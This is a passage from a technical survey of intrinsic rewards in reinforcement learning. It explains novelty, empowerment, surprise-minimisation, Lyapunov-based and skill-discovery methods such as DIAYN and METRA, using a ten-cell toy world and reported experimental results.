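The distance between two states depends on the representation used to measure it. Seo and colleagues randomly changed the background colour in images of a robot, then searched for nearest neighbours. Using raw pixels, they found images with similar backgrounds, whatever the robot's pose. When they instead used the averaged outputs of several networks with random weights, the search returned similar poses against different colours.

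APT learns its representation by contrastive learning, in which two copies of an image, slightly shifted and with altered colours, form a matching pair. RE3 uses a random network that never trains, so the distance between any two states stays the same throughout. The two papers' results differ on which is better. In Liu and Abbeel's Atari tests, using a fixed random network lowered the median score from 47.5 to 33.2. When Seo and colleagues pretrained a one-legged robot called Hopper, its true joint states had higher entropy with the random network than with either of two learned representations. Liu and Abbeel pretrained for 250 million steps and Seo and colleagues for 500,000, so a learned representation may need longer to become useful. Yarats and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning a good representation requires varied data and the agent needs a good representation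 to find that data.

Random pictures are a harder problem, because they raise entropy even when the agent doesn't explore. Leaving the lamp aside, the ten-cell agent can make 17 different observations: nine cells without a television and cell 7 with eight pictures. To maximise the entropy of its observations, it has to make all 17 equally often, so it spends 8/17 of its time (47%) in front of the television. With a thousand pictures, the share would be 99%, and the agent would have a nearly perfect entropy score while hardly ever visiting the rest of the row. This helps explain why APT almost never succeeded in the noisy mazes of Joseph and colleagues.

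### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

Lifetime novelty also fades. Once the agent knows the first few rooms of a game, it has no reason to walk through them again, even if they lead somewhere new. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combine two kinds of novelty to avoid this:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜᵉᵖⁱˢᵒᵈⁱᶜ × min{max{αₜ, 1}, 5}.

The episodic part is an approximate count bonus, 1/√*n*, where *n* measures how closely the current state resembles its nearest neighbours in a memory of the current episode. The memory starts each episode empty, so every room counts as new again. The factor αₜ measures lifetime novelty. It is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error of random network distillation exceeds its average, so an error two standard deviations above average triples the reward. The factor is limited to between 1 and 5. A below-average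 error therefore leaves the reward unchanged, and the reward doesn't die out as the world becomes familiar.

The memory holds representations from an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this choice in the Random Disco Maze, with no task reward. Each episode has a new maze, each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random at every step, and touching a wall ends the episode. With the inverse model, the agent followed each corridor as far as it could, then backtracked to the next unexplored branch, sometimes over dozens of steps. With random features, it learned to avoid the walls and then moved back and forth between two positions, where the changing colours kept producing new images. An agent trained on random network distillation did not explore the maze either.

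In an agent with a single policy and game scores included in its reward, the lifetime factor raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* from 3,000 to 8,700 points but lowered it in *Pitfall!* from 15,200 to 9,400, though *Pitfall!* results varied widely between runs. The timer on the *Pitfall!* screen, which makes old rooms look new, may explain the drop. The full agent learns several policies with different weights on the bonus. Its successor, Agent57, adds a controller that chooses among them, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021). With Never Give Up, Keller and colleagues also got their best zero-shot and few-shot results on image-based tasks that combine several steps.

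### Elliptical episodic bonuses

Episodic novelty matters most when every episode takes place somewhere new. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, examined three methods designed for such environments, each with a different main formula and a count of visits within the episode. All three failed when the researchers removed the count. Their own method, E3B, replaces it with a bonus that works for continuous representations:

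*b*ₜ = φ(*s*ₜ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ φ(*s*ₜ), with *C* = Σ φ(*s*ᵢ)φ(*s*ᵢ)ᵀ + λ*I*.

The sum runs over the earlier states in the episode, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes *C* invertible. *C* records how much the earlier representations vary in each direction, and the bonus is large when the new representation points in a direction where they varied little. In the ten-cell world, φ could be a list of ten numbers with a 1 for the current cell and 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of *C* then contains each cell's visit count plus λ, so visiting a cell with *N* earlier visits gives a bonus of 1/(*N* + λ). With λ = 0.1, the bonus drops from 10 on the first visit to 0.91 on the second, much faster than the square-root bonus does.

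E3B also takes φ from an inverse model, but unlike Never Give Up it has no lifetime term. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on NetHack, the observation includes a clock, so no two observations in an episode are the same and counting exact observations fails. Counting only the agent's positions solved a task with several rooms but failed on one that required a magic item. Counting only the game's text messages solved the magic item task but failed on the one with several rooms. E3B did well on both kinds of task without anyone having to choose what to count. Henaff and colleagues also trained agents with no task reward in simulated houses and tested them in new ones. E3B agents revealed significantly more of the floor plan than agents trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation or NovelD.

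Adding these bonuses to a task reward may change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that neither E3B nor NovelD has the mathematical form that would rule this out.

### What reward-free exploration can guarantee

How much must an agent explore before it is ready for any task? Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for worlds small enough to list in a table, with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps. The agent first explores without reward. Someone then supplies a reward function, worth at most 1 per step, and a planner has to find a good policy from the stored data alone. Their algorithm has four stages:

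1. For each state and time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and trains policies to earn it.
2. It picks policies at random from this collection, runs them and stores what happens.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition from the stored data.
4. For each reward function that someone supplies, it plans a policy using these estimates.

With high probability, every policy it produces has an average total reward within ε of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. The guarantee also holds when some states have only a tiny probability of being reached under any policy, because those states add almost nothing to any policy's total reward.

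Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the algorithm needs *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least about *H*²*S*²*A*/ε². If the reward is known in advance, about *H*²*SA*/ε² are enough, so preparing for every task takes roughly *S* times as much data. In the ten-cell world, which has 34 states counting the lamp and the pictures, that factor is 34. A policy that exactly maximised state entropy would cover the states about as well, but Jin and colleagues calculate that an earlier algorithm for finding such a policy approximately would need an amount of data that grows with *S*⁵.

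These bounds are of little use for images because the theory treats every possible image as a separate state and assumes that data about one reveals nothing about the others. Even if each pixel were only black or white, there would be 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images of 84 by 84 pixels. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) removes the dependence on *S* for worlds whose transitions and rewards are linear in a known list of features. The data needed then grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the episode. If the best policy's value function is linear but the transitions and rewards are not, the data needed can grow exponentially. Neither result applies to APT or Never Give Up, whose networks learn their features during exploration.

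### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reward variety in what the agent does as well as in where it ends up. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent maximises the average of

Σ γᵗ [α*H*(*A*|*s*ₜ) + β*H*(*S*′|*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The first term, weighted by α, is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and the second, weighted by β, is the entropy of the next state given that action. The reward does not depend on past visits, so it does not shrink as states become familiar.

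In the ten-cell world with β = 0, the best policy is to choose among the three actions at random in every cell, which earns α log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58α bits per step. The objective produces more interesting behaviour when some states cut off future choices, as death does, though the designer still has to define what counts as death. A dead agent has only one "action" left and earns nothing, so an agent trained on this objective avoids death and looks for food without any reward for eating.

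In the researchers' simulations, an agent that needed food roamed through four rooms instead of staying near one food source. A mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food. An agent controlling a pole on a cart swung it through many angles, which the researchers call dancing, while an agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright. In another test, the state included the position of a pet behind a fence. As β increased, the agent left the fence open more of the time, because the pet's movements added to the entropy of the next state. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, although the pet contributes to the reward only as a source of variety. The television can provide variety in the same way, and an agent that presses in cell 7 stays in front of it and earns 3β bits per step.

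## Rewards for control and stability

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how many different outcomes an agent could reliably bring about from its current state. It doesn't count variety that the agent cannot influence.

### Empowerment

The empowerment of a state *s* is the largest mutual information that an agent there can create between a sequence of *K* actions, written *a*, and the state *s*′ in which it ends up:

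*E*(*s*) = max over ω of *I*(*a*; *s*′ | *s*),

where ω gives the probability of choosing each action sequence. In a world without randomness, this equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *K* steps, as Mohamed and Rezende (2015) show in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

In cell 0 of the ten-cell world, moving left and pressing both leave the agent where it is, while moving right takes it to cell 1. These two outcomes give a one-step empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Every interior cell, including the lamp cell, has three outcomes and so log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In two steps, an agent starting in cell 2 can reach any cell from 0 to 4, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. From cell 4, the lamp cell, it can reach any cell from 2 to 6 with the lamp unchanged, or cell 3 or 5 with the lamp switched. These seven outcomes give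 log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, the highest value in the row. An agent rewarded for two-step empowerment would therefore walk to the lamp and stay there.

Cell 7 has the same 2.32 bits as cell 2. The television adds nothing, because the agent cannot choose the picture.

The maximum in the formula matters because different sequences can have the same result. Of the nine two-step sequences from cell 2, three bring the agent back to cell 2 and only one takes it to cell 4. Choosing among the nine uniformly at random gives 2.20 bits. To get 2.32, the agent must choose so that all five end cells are equally likely. Mohamed and Rezende use these choices only to calculate a state's value. A separate policy then moves the agent towards states with high values.

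Adding up one-step values can miss control that requires several actions. Belikov gives the example of a machine in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and a display then shows whether the two choices differ. If the agent makes both choices at random, neither choice alone carries any information about the display, but together they determine it, so the two-step value is 1 bit.

### Estimating empowerment

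The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through every action sequence and every state. With *N* actions, *S* states and sequences of *K* steps, its running time grows as *N*ᴷ*S*². Five actions over five steps make only 3,125 sequences, but a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. The algorithm also needs the probability of every transition, which the agent does not know.

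Mohamed and Rezende instead maximise a quantity that is never larger than the true mutual information. They train a decoder, *q*, to guess the action sequence from the first and last states:

*I*(*a*; *s*′ | *s*) ≥ *H*(*a* | *s*) + average of log *q*(*a* | *s*, *s*′).

The two sides are equal if the decoder assigns the correct probabilities. With three equally likely actions in cell 2, a perfect decoder gives the full 1.58 bits. A decoder that assigns the right action a probability of 1/2 gives 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits. The decoder can learn from ordinary experience, without knowing the transition probabilities.

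In rooms with at most 400 states, empowerment estimated from images peaked in the same places as the exact values, in the middle of an empty room and near the doors between two rooms. A fixed box lowered empowerment around it, while a movable box raised it. In other tests, the agent built a wall to stop flowing lava and kept away from a predator that would have sent it back to a random position. All of these tests used a five-step horizon.

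Longer and noisier problems need a better estimate. One approach is to count skills, which are behaviours that a policy carries out when it receives a particular code. To measure the largest possible set of skills, a program has to try many sets from many states, and earlier methods needed a simulator for this. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, use a model that predicts only a compressed code for the final state. A second network, the encoder, computes a code from the state the agent actually reached. The score is

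information about the skill in the predicted code − average mismatch between the two codes.

The first term is high if different skills use different actions. The second term corrects for different actions that have the same result. In cell 2, the model might assign different codes to left-then-right and right-then-left, but both end in the same state, so the encoder cannot match both codes.

In one of Levy and colleagues' tests, the environment moved the agent to a random one of four rooms after every action, and the agent could carry an object. Their method learned skills with 8.6 nats of empowerment, or about 5,400 distinguishable behaviours. Another method reached 8.7 nats with the true simulator but only 1.8 with a learned one. However, Levy and colleagues' skills are fixed action sequences that cannot respond to events, so their method may measure only short-term empowerment. It also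 needed a lot of computing power even for worlds with a simple underlying state.

### Empowerment in larger worlds

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, use skills that can respond to events. They distinguish effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of skills conveys about later states, from potential empowerment, the most information that any set could convey. Their method trains two policies. In each episode, the first policy moves the agent to a starting place, and the second carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. A classifier then predicts which skill was used from the states that follow. More accurate predictions give the starting place a higher estimated empowerment, which is the first policy's reward.

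Ji and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ant in an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 numbers describing the ant and the ball, the first policy took the ant to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When they measured it over the ball's position alone, the ant walked to the ball and kicked it in different directions depending on the skill. Training with Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable in both versions and left the ant mostly stationary.

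In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic exploration method that Ji and colleagues cite with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, made tools, and dodged or killed enemies. In one run it built a house from plants and crafting tables early in training. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it did not learn the more complex crafting.

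For these results, the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out its health because learning to control it could include learning to lower it. Many of the game's achievements involve collecting, making or placing items, so this choice probably accounts for part of the lead.

Even without such a choice, the measure can favour pointless control. Belikov warns that an agent could keep playing with a switch that has many settings. With continuous actions, empowerment can be infinite, because a next state that reveals the action to unlimited precision can carry unlimited information. Limiting the size of actions and adding noise keeps the value finite. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that empower people, objects that the measure can't be clearly interpreted as an ability to reach goals. In cell 2, it counts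 five reachable cells whether or not anyone wants to be in them.

### Learning representations from control

Empowerment can also teach an agent which parts of an observation matter. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study the network that predicts a skill from the state where the skill began and a later state. The network represents each state separately, and the two representations work differently.

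The forward representation encodes the starting state and groups states that offer the same futures, so two positions in a maze that differ only in wall colour have the same forward representation. The backward representation encodes the later state and groups states that the agent reaches in the same way. If chance decides whether the agent finds a door locked or open, the two outcomes have the same backward representation because the same actions led to both. Their forward representations differ because an open door offers more futures. In a small example, forcing the two representations to group states in the same way cut the measured empowerment from 0.69 nats to zero.

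Bastankhah and colleagues divide the world into three parts: what the agent can influence, what it cannot influence but must take into account, and what it cannot influence and does not need to take into account. The television belongs to the last part. They prove that an agent can maximise empowerment while ignoring that part, and that the simplest solution ignores it. The proof does not cover noise that the agent can trigger, such as the remote-controlled television in Burda and colleagues' maze. The guarantee that the representation keeps everything relevant is narrower still, because it holds only if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and well connected.

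Bastankhah and colleagues tested three environments, one of them a kitchen seen through a camera, and added random numbers or pixels to the observations that changed independently of the agent. The learned representation responded at least about a thousand times more strongly to the real state than to this noise. They then froze the representation and trained new policies on it with a task reward. These policies did substantially better than policies that received the noisy observations directly.

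### Surprise minimisation

An agent can also use its control to keep its world predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward the agent for states that resemble those it has already seen in the current episode:

*r*ₜ = log *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁),

where *p* is a density model that starts afresh in each episode and updates after every step. The policy receives the model's parameters as well as the state, so it can learn how its present actions will change later rewards.

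Suppose the agent has spent nine steps in cell 0 and one in cell 1, and the model uses these shares as probabilities. Staying in cell 0 earns log₂ 0.9 = −0.15, while moving to cell 1 earns log₂ 0.1 = −3.32. The agent therefore stays in cell 0, though it would do equally well staying in any other cell except 7. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can find a place where nothing happens and never leave, which critics call the dark-room problem.

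The agent would have a reason to leave cell 0 if the television were visible from every cell except 9. Standing still would then bring 3 bits of surprise at every step, so the agent would do better to cross the unfamiliar cells and settle in cell 9. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this search for stability in an unpredictable world with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. Their closest experiment was a haunted house in which enemies chased the agent, and a safe room lay behind doors that moved between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise at first, but it reached the room only when the researchers added a count bonus for exploration.

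In other unstable environments, the reward worked by itself. The agent played *Tetris* almost perfectly, since clearing rows keeps the board looking familiar. It also dodged fireballs in *Doom*. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff and stayed on a pedestal while the researchers threw objects at it. Agents trained with random network distillation or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

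Berseth and colleagues suggest measuring how far each kind of agent can change the entropy of its states compared with random play. In *Tetris*, the surprise minimiser lowered their estimate of entropy by 11.9, while random network distillation raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the figures were a fall of 2.9 and a rise of 17.2. They expect surprise minimisation to work in games like *Tetris* and do poorly in most Atari games, which are more like *Berzerk*.

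Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. A simple algorithm selects one objective at the start of each episode, then receives a score:

|*H*(episode) − *H*(random)| / *H*(random),

where *H* is the entropy of the visited states. If random play gives 2 bits, avoiding surprise gives 1.8 and seeking it gives 3.2, the scores are 0.1 and 0.6. The algorithm will mostly choose to seek surprise, although it sometimes tries the other option.

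In a maze, the surprise minimiser stood still, while the adaptive agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal. In *Tetris*, the adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise and survived. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, it also avoided surprise and caught more than half of them, because each catch removed a source of change. In a small field, random movement already caught most of the butterflies, so avoiding them changed the entropy about as much as catching them, and the agent settled on seeking surprise. The method gets an agent out of a dark room if exploring changes entropy more than staying still does, but the behaviour that changes entropy more is not necessarily more useful.

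### Controllable Information Production

Controllable Information Production rewards an agent for being in states where small errors would grow quickly if left uncorrected. This encourages a robot hanging motionless from a bar to stand up, whereas a reward for avoiding surprise would not, because hanging still is already predictable. Shah and Tiomkin (2026) introduced the quantity in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*. In October 2026, Shah, Chung and colleagues published a version for reinforcement learning, Forward Controllable Information Production (F-CIP), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*.

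The quantity comes from chaos theory. Suppose two copies of a balanced pole start in almost the same state and receive the same fixed sequence of forces. If the gap between them grows twentyfold in a second, it grows at a rate of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats per second. Such rates are called Lyapunov exponents, and a system has one for each independent direction in which its state can differ. F-CIP estimates the sum of the positive ones. The forces are fixed only in this calculation, since the real agent has to keep correcting errors to remain upright.

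The original method worked backwards from the end of a movement, so the reward for one step depended on everything that followed. F-CIP can calculate it as the agent moves:

*r*ₜ = ln det(*M*ₜ + *F*ₜᵀ*F*ₜ).

The matrix *F*ₜ describes how a small change in the current state would alter the next one, and *M*ₜ summarises earlier steps. Both the policy and the value function receive *M*ₜ. If the state is a single number and errors in it double at each step, *F* is 2 and the reward settles at ln 4, twice the growth rate of ln 2. If the errors halve instead, the reward fades to 0, so stable states earn no reward in the long run, however familiar or varied they are.

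Shah and colleagues trained agents without a task reward to control a pole on a cart, a double pendulum, a triple pendulum and a flat humanoid-like figure called a gibbon. They scored each agent on its average height near the end of the episode, from 0 for hanging to 1 for fully upright. Agents trained with F-CIP scored 0.98 or 0.99 on all four, while those trained with the four other intrinsic rewards scored at most 0.68. The measure favours F-CIP, because a reward for varied states gives an agent no reason to hold one pose. The gibbon also began half of its training episodes near the upright position, so it did not always have to learn to stand up from hanging.

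The running and hopping results used a task reward. After pretraining on F-CIP alone, Shah and colleagues gradually added a reward for forward velocity and kept F-CIP as part of the total. The two-legged walker then ran upright at 4.53 metres per second, with an average torso height of 1.19 metres. With the velocity reward alone, it moved almost as fast but scooted along the ground at a height of 0.46 metres. A one-legged hopper also learned to hop upright. The F-CIP walker scored 0.60 on the full hand-designed task reward, which was used only to evaluate it, compared with 0.10 for velocity alone and 0.78 for an agent trained on the full reward. Agents pretrained on other intrinsic rewards also scooted, but they stopped receiving those rewards when the velocity reward began, while the F-CIP agent kept its own.

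F-CIP has a problem similar to that of the noisy television. The pendulums could earn reward by spinning freely, and the hopper by thrashing about, until the researchers added resistance to the joints. The method also takes *F*ₜ directly from the simulator. A physical robot would have to learn it from data, which Shah and colleagues have not yet tried.

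## Rewards for distinct skills

A single policy can learn a whole repertoire of behaviours if it earns reward for making them easy to tell apart. Each behaviour, or skill, has a code *z*, and training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a code at random at the start of an episode and gives it to the policy.
2. The policy chooses its actions from the current state and the code, which stays the same throughout the episode.
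3. A classifier, *q*, estimates from the visited states how probable each code is.
4. The more probability the classifier assigns to the correct code, the more reward the policy earns.
5. Both networks train on what happened.

The designer chooses the number of codes but not the behaviour each one produces. If one code happens to take the agent left slightly more often than the others do, the classifier learns this, and the policy then earns reward for going left when given that code.

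### From mutual information to a reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, derive the reward from the mutual information between the skill and the state:

*I*(*S*;*Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*S*) = average of [log *p*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*)].

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing code *z*, and *p*(*z*|*s*) is the probability that the agent was using *z*, given that it visited *s*. The program does not know *p*(*z*|*s*), so it uses the classifier's estimate *q*(*z*|*s*). As with Mohamed and Rezende's decoder, the resulting estimate is never above the true mutual information. The method, called DIAYN after the paper's title, increases this estimate by giving the policy the reward

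*r* = log *q*(*z*|*s*) − log *p*(*z*).

With eight equally likely codes, −log₂ *p*(*z*) is 3 bits. The reward is 3 bits in a state that identifies the code with certainty and 0 in a state that leaves all eight codes equally likely. Although −log *p*(*z*) is constant here, it matters in environments where the agent can end the episode. Without it, the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

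Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this amounts to empowerment for an agent whose "actions" are whole skills.

### Variational Intrinsic Control and DIAYN

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, had used the same reward two years earlier, but their classifier received only the state in which a skill ended. They tested it with 30 codes in a grid world that randomly pushed the agent after one step in five. The agent learned to go to different small areas for different codes.

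Another of their tests showed why skills should respond to events. In a grid of four rooms with random pushes, an agent that observed its position as it moved learned to reach the equivalent of 46 distinguishable places, compared with about 5 for an agent that knew only its starting position.

Gregor and colleagues had trouble training the code-based version with neural networks because the reward kept changing as the classifier learned. The reward also discouraged exploration. In a new state, the classifier has not yet learned which code leads there and will probably predict the wrong one, so the agent receives little reward and has no incentive to return.

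DIAYN made three changes to Variational Intrinsic Control. Its classifier uses every state in the episode, so the policy gets reward more often. The policy also earns a small bonus for acting randomly within each skill. Finally, all codes remain equally likely. Variational Intrinsic Control could learn how often to use each code, so the policy trained more on codes that already produced distinct behaviour. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran this earlier method on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it soon used only a handful of codes.

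With DIAYN, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but none of its skills took it in a straight line. Some skills also solved two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, although the agent had never received the reward for either task. Kutscher and colleagues used DIAYN as one of their methods with the simulated fruit fly.

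### Why skills can stand still

Suppose the ten-cell agent starts in cell 0 and has two equally likely codes, A and B. With code A it stays in cell 0, and with code B it moves to cell 1 and stays there. Once the classifier has learned this, the agent earns log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit at every step, the most that two codes can earn. Walking to cell 9 with code B would also earn 1 bit per step, so the agent has no reason to go further. It might even earn less at first, because a classifier that has not been trained on data from cell 5 may give both codes a probability of ½ there, making the reward 0.

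More codes would help in this small world because, ignoring the lamp, ten codes need ten different cells to earn their maximum of 3.32 bits. But a robot can adopt many poses that a classifier can tell apart without leaving its starting place. Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts in the centre of a circle. It can stay near the centre and divide the circle into slices, one for each skill, so adding skills may only make the slices thinner.

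Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, say that skill methods based on mutual information often end up with simple, static behaviours because mutual information depends on whether a classifier can distinguish two skills, not on how far apart they take the agent.

DIAYN's bonus for random actions should counteract this slightly. It favours larger territories because a skill that moves randomly needs room to do so without entering another skill's states. In the ten-cell world, the agent could use code A to wander over cells 0 to 4, avoiding only the step from 4 to 5. Its actions would have an average entropy of about 1.5 bits. Staying in cell 0 allows two actions, left and press, so the entropy is at most 1 bit. Staying in cell 1 allows only pressing, so the entropy is 0. Eysenbach and colleagues gave this entropy a weight of 0.1, so wandering adds 0.15 bits to the main reward of 1 bit,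 while staying in cell 0 adds at most 0.1.

"Diversity Is All You Need" states that the unique optimum on a grid is to divide the states evenly between the skills. But its proof shows only that an even division is one optimum when the entropy bonus is left out. Without that bonus, two skills that each stay in a different cell are also optimal.

A designer can also choose which differences between skills to reward. For a navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the classifier only the ant's centre of mass, so a skill had to move the whole body to be distinguishable from the others. This improved the results on the task, but it gave the agent some information about the task in advance. Other researchers use human preferences to guide which skills an agent learns.

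### DADS

DADS, short for Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills, rewards skills whose effects are both distinct and predictable. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that build long behaviours out of shorter ones, explains that skills with unpredictable effects are difficult to combine in sequence. DADS trains a network, *q*(*s*′|*s*,*z*), to predict the next state from the current state and the code. Its reward compares that prediction with the average prediction for *L* randomly drawn codes. In the notation of *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), this is

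*r* = log [*q*(*s*′|*s*,*z*) / Σᵢ *q*(*s*′|*s*,*z*ᵢ)] + log *L*.

Suppose that in cell 3 the agent always moves left with code A and right with code B. After it moves left with code A, the correct prediction has probability 1 given that code and ½ on average over the two codes, so the reward is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. The television's picture adds nothing to the reward, because its probability is ⅛ with either code.

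*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) introduced the method and reported that the half-cheetah learned to run in both directions. The reward discouraged flips because their landings were hard to predict. The method also works with continuous codes, so the designer does not have to choose the number of skills in advance. In some experiments, however, the network predicted only the body's horizontal coordinates, so the designer had again specified that skills should differ in where they go.

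DADS does not require the agent to travel far either. The agent can go to cell 0 and stay there under code A, and do the same with cell 1 under code B. The two codes then have different, predictable results in both cells, and the agent earns 1 bit per step without visiting cell 2.

### CIC

Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, combine skills with a reward for varied behaviour. CIC, short for Contrastive Intrinsic Control, uses the symmetry of mutual information:

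*I*(*τ*;*z*) = *H*(*τ*) − *H*(*τ*|*z*),

where *τ* stands for a transition from one state to the next. DIAYN's version contains the entropy of the codes, which is fixed. This version contains the entropy of the behaviour itself. CIC uses contrastive learning to match transitions with the codes that produced them, and this gives it a representation of behaviour. The agent's reward is the entropy of these representations, which the program estimates from nearest neighbours, as APT does. The codes therefore influence the reward only through the representation.

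On the two-phase benchmark described earlier, CIC did 1.79 times as well as earlier skill methods and 1.18 times as well as the next best exploration method of any kind. But in Park and colleagues' longer-distance tests, it left large parts of the environments unexplored.

### METRA

METRA, short for Metric-Aware Abstraction, makes the reward depend on how far the agent travels. In an earlier method with a similar aim, from *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019), agents learned to estimate how many steps separate two states and then tried to reach the states furthest away. Their skills took simulated robots further from the start than DIAYN's did, although distance from the start was also the measure the researchers used to compare the two methods.

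METRA's code *z* is usually a direction, and its reward is the distance the agent moves in that direction within a learned representation φ:

*r* = (φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*, with ‖φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)‖ ≤ 1 for adjacent states.

Two states are adjacent if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. Because of the limit, two states can be far apart in the representation only if many steps separate them in the environment. Without the limit, the program could increase the reward indefinitely by stretching the representation.

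In the ten-cell world, φ could be the cell number, and *z* could be +1 or −1. With code +1, the step rewards add up to the final value of φ minus its starting value. An agent that walks from cell 0 to cell 9 earns 9, one that stops in cell 1 earns 1, and one that stands still earns 0. The television can earn the agent little, because any of its eight pictures can follow any other in one step. The pictures all lie within one unit of each other, while the row of cells is nine units long.

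A robot's joints can form so many combinations of angles that an agent trying to visit every state may never run out of new ones near its start. METRA's learned representation, φ, has only a few dimensions, so METRA uses them for the changes that take the most steps, such as moving across the floor. Park and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a linear version of METRA is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data by the directions in which it varies most.

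METRA was tested against 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, without any task reward. The agents used joint readings to control an ant and a half-cheetah, and small camera images to control a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm in a kitchen. Only METRA learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around in various directions. Curiosity and entropy methods mostly produced chaotic movements and did not fully explore the ant's surroundings, though they did reasonably well in the kitchen.

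The skills also helped with specific tasks. When a second policy learned to choose among the frozen skills, METRA did best or nearly best on all five tasks. It also did best on five goal-reaching tasks without further training. To reach a goal *g*, the agent used the direction from φ(*s*) to φ(*g*) as its code.

Parts of the experimental set-up favoured this kind of skill. The floor had different colours in different places, so the agent could work out where it was from the camera images. In the four environments with moving bodies, the exploration score counted positions rather than poses. METRA also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, although getting down from a ledge may take one step and getting back up may take many. Park and colleagues did not test it on Atari games or in environments that change over time. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with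 Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that images remain difficult for related methods that infer a skill from a few rewarded examples.

### Why METRA works

Park and colleagues presented METRA as an alternative to mutual information. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success.

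Zheng and colleagues first noticed that METRA's program keeps only the average squared distance between adjacent states at or below 1, rather than limiting every distance to one unit. After 20 million steps with the ant, that average was 0.988, but some individual distances exceeded the limit. They then showed that the formula for training φ closely approximates a contrastive estimate of the mutual information between codes and transitions. Replacing METRA's formula with that estimate made no difference to how much the ant explored.

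The estimate for one transition has two terms:

(φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z* − log [average over codes *z*′ of exp((φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*)) · *z*′)].

METRA trains φ on something close to the whole expression but rewards the policy with the first term alone. With the codes +1 and −1, the whole expression gives 0.57 nats for a step of one unit in the right direction and 0.67 for a step of two units. It can never give more than 0.69 nats (1 bit), which is what the agent earned by standing in cell 0 or cell 1. The first term alone gives 1 and 2 for the same two steps and has no such limit.

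When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back into the reward, their agent failed to discover skills. They therefore defend using mutual information to learn the representation, but agree that maximising it directly is not enough to produce exploration.

Zheng and colleagues' method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), uses the contrastive estimate for φ and the same policy reward as METRA. It performed about as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks, with fewer components. It depended heavily on multiplying the change in φ by the code, and performance collapsed when they tried three other ways of comparing the two. They do not know how well CSF would work in Craftax, which has many objects, random events and hidden parts of the map.

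### Which policies the skills can include

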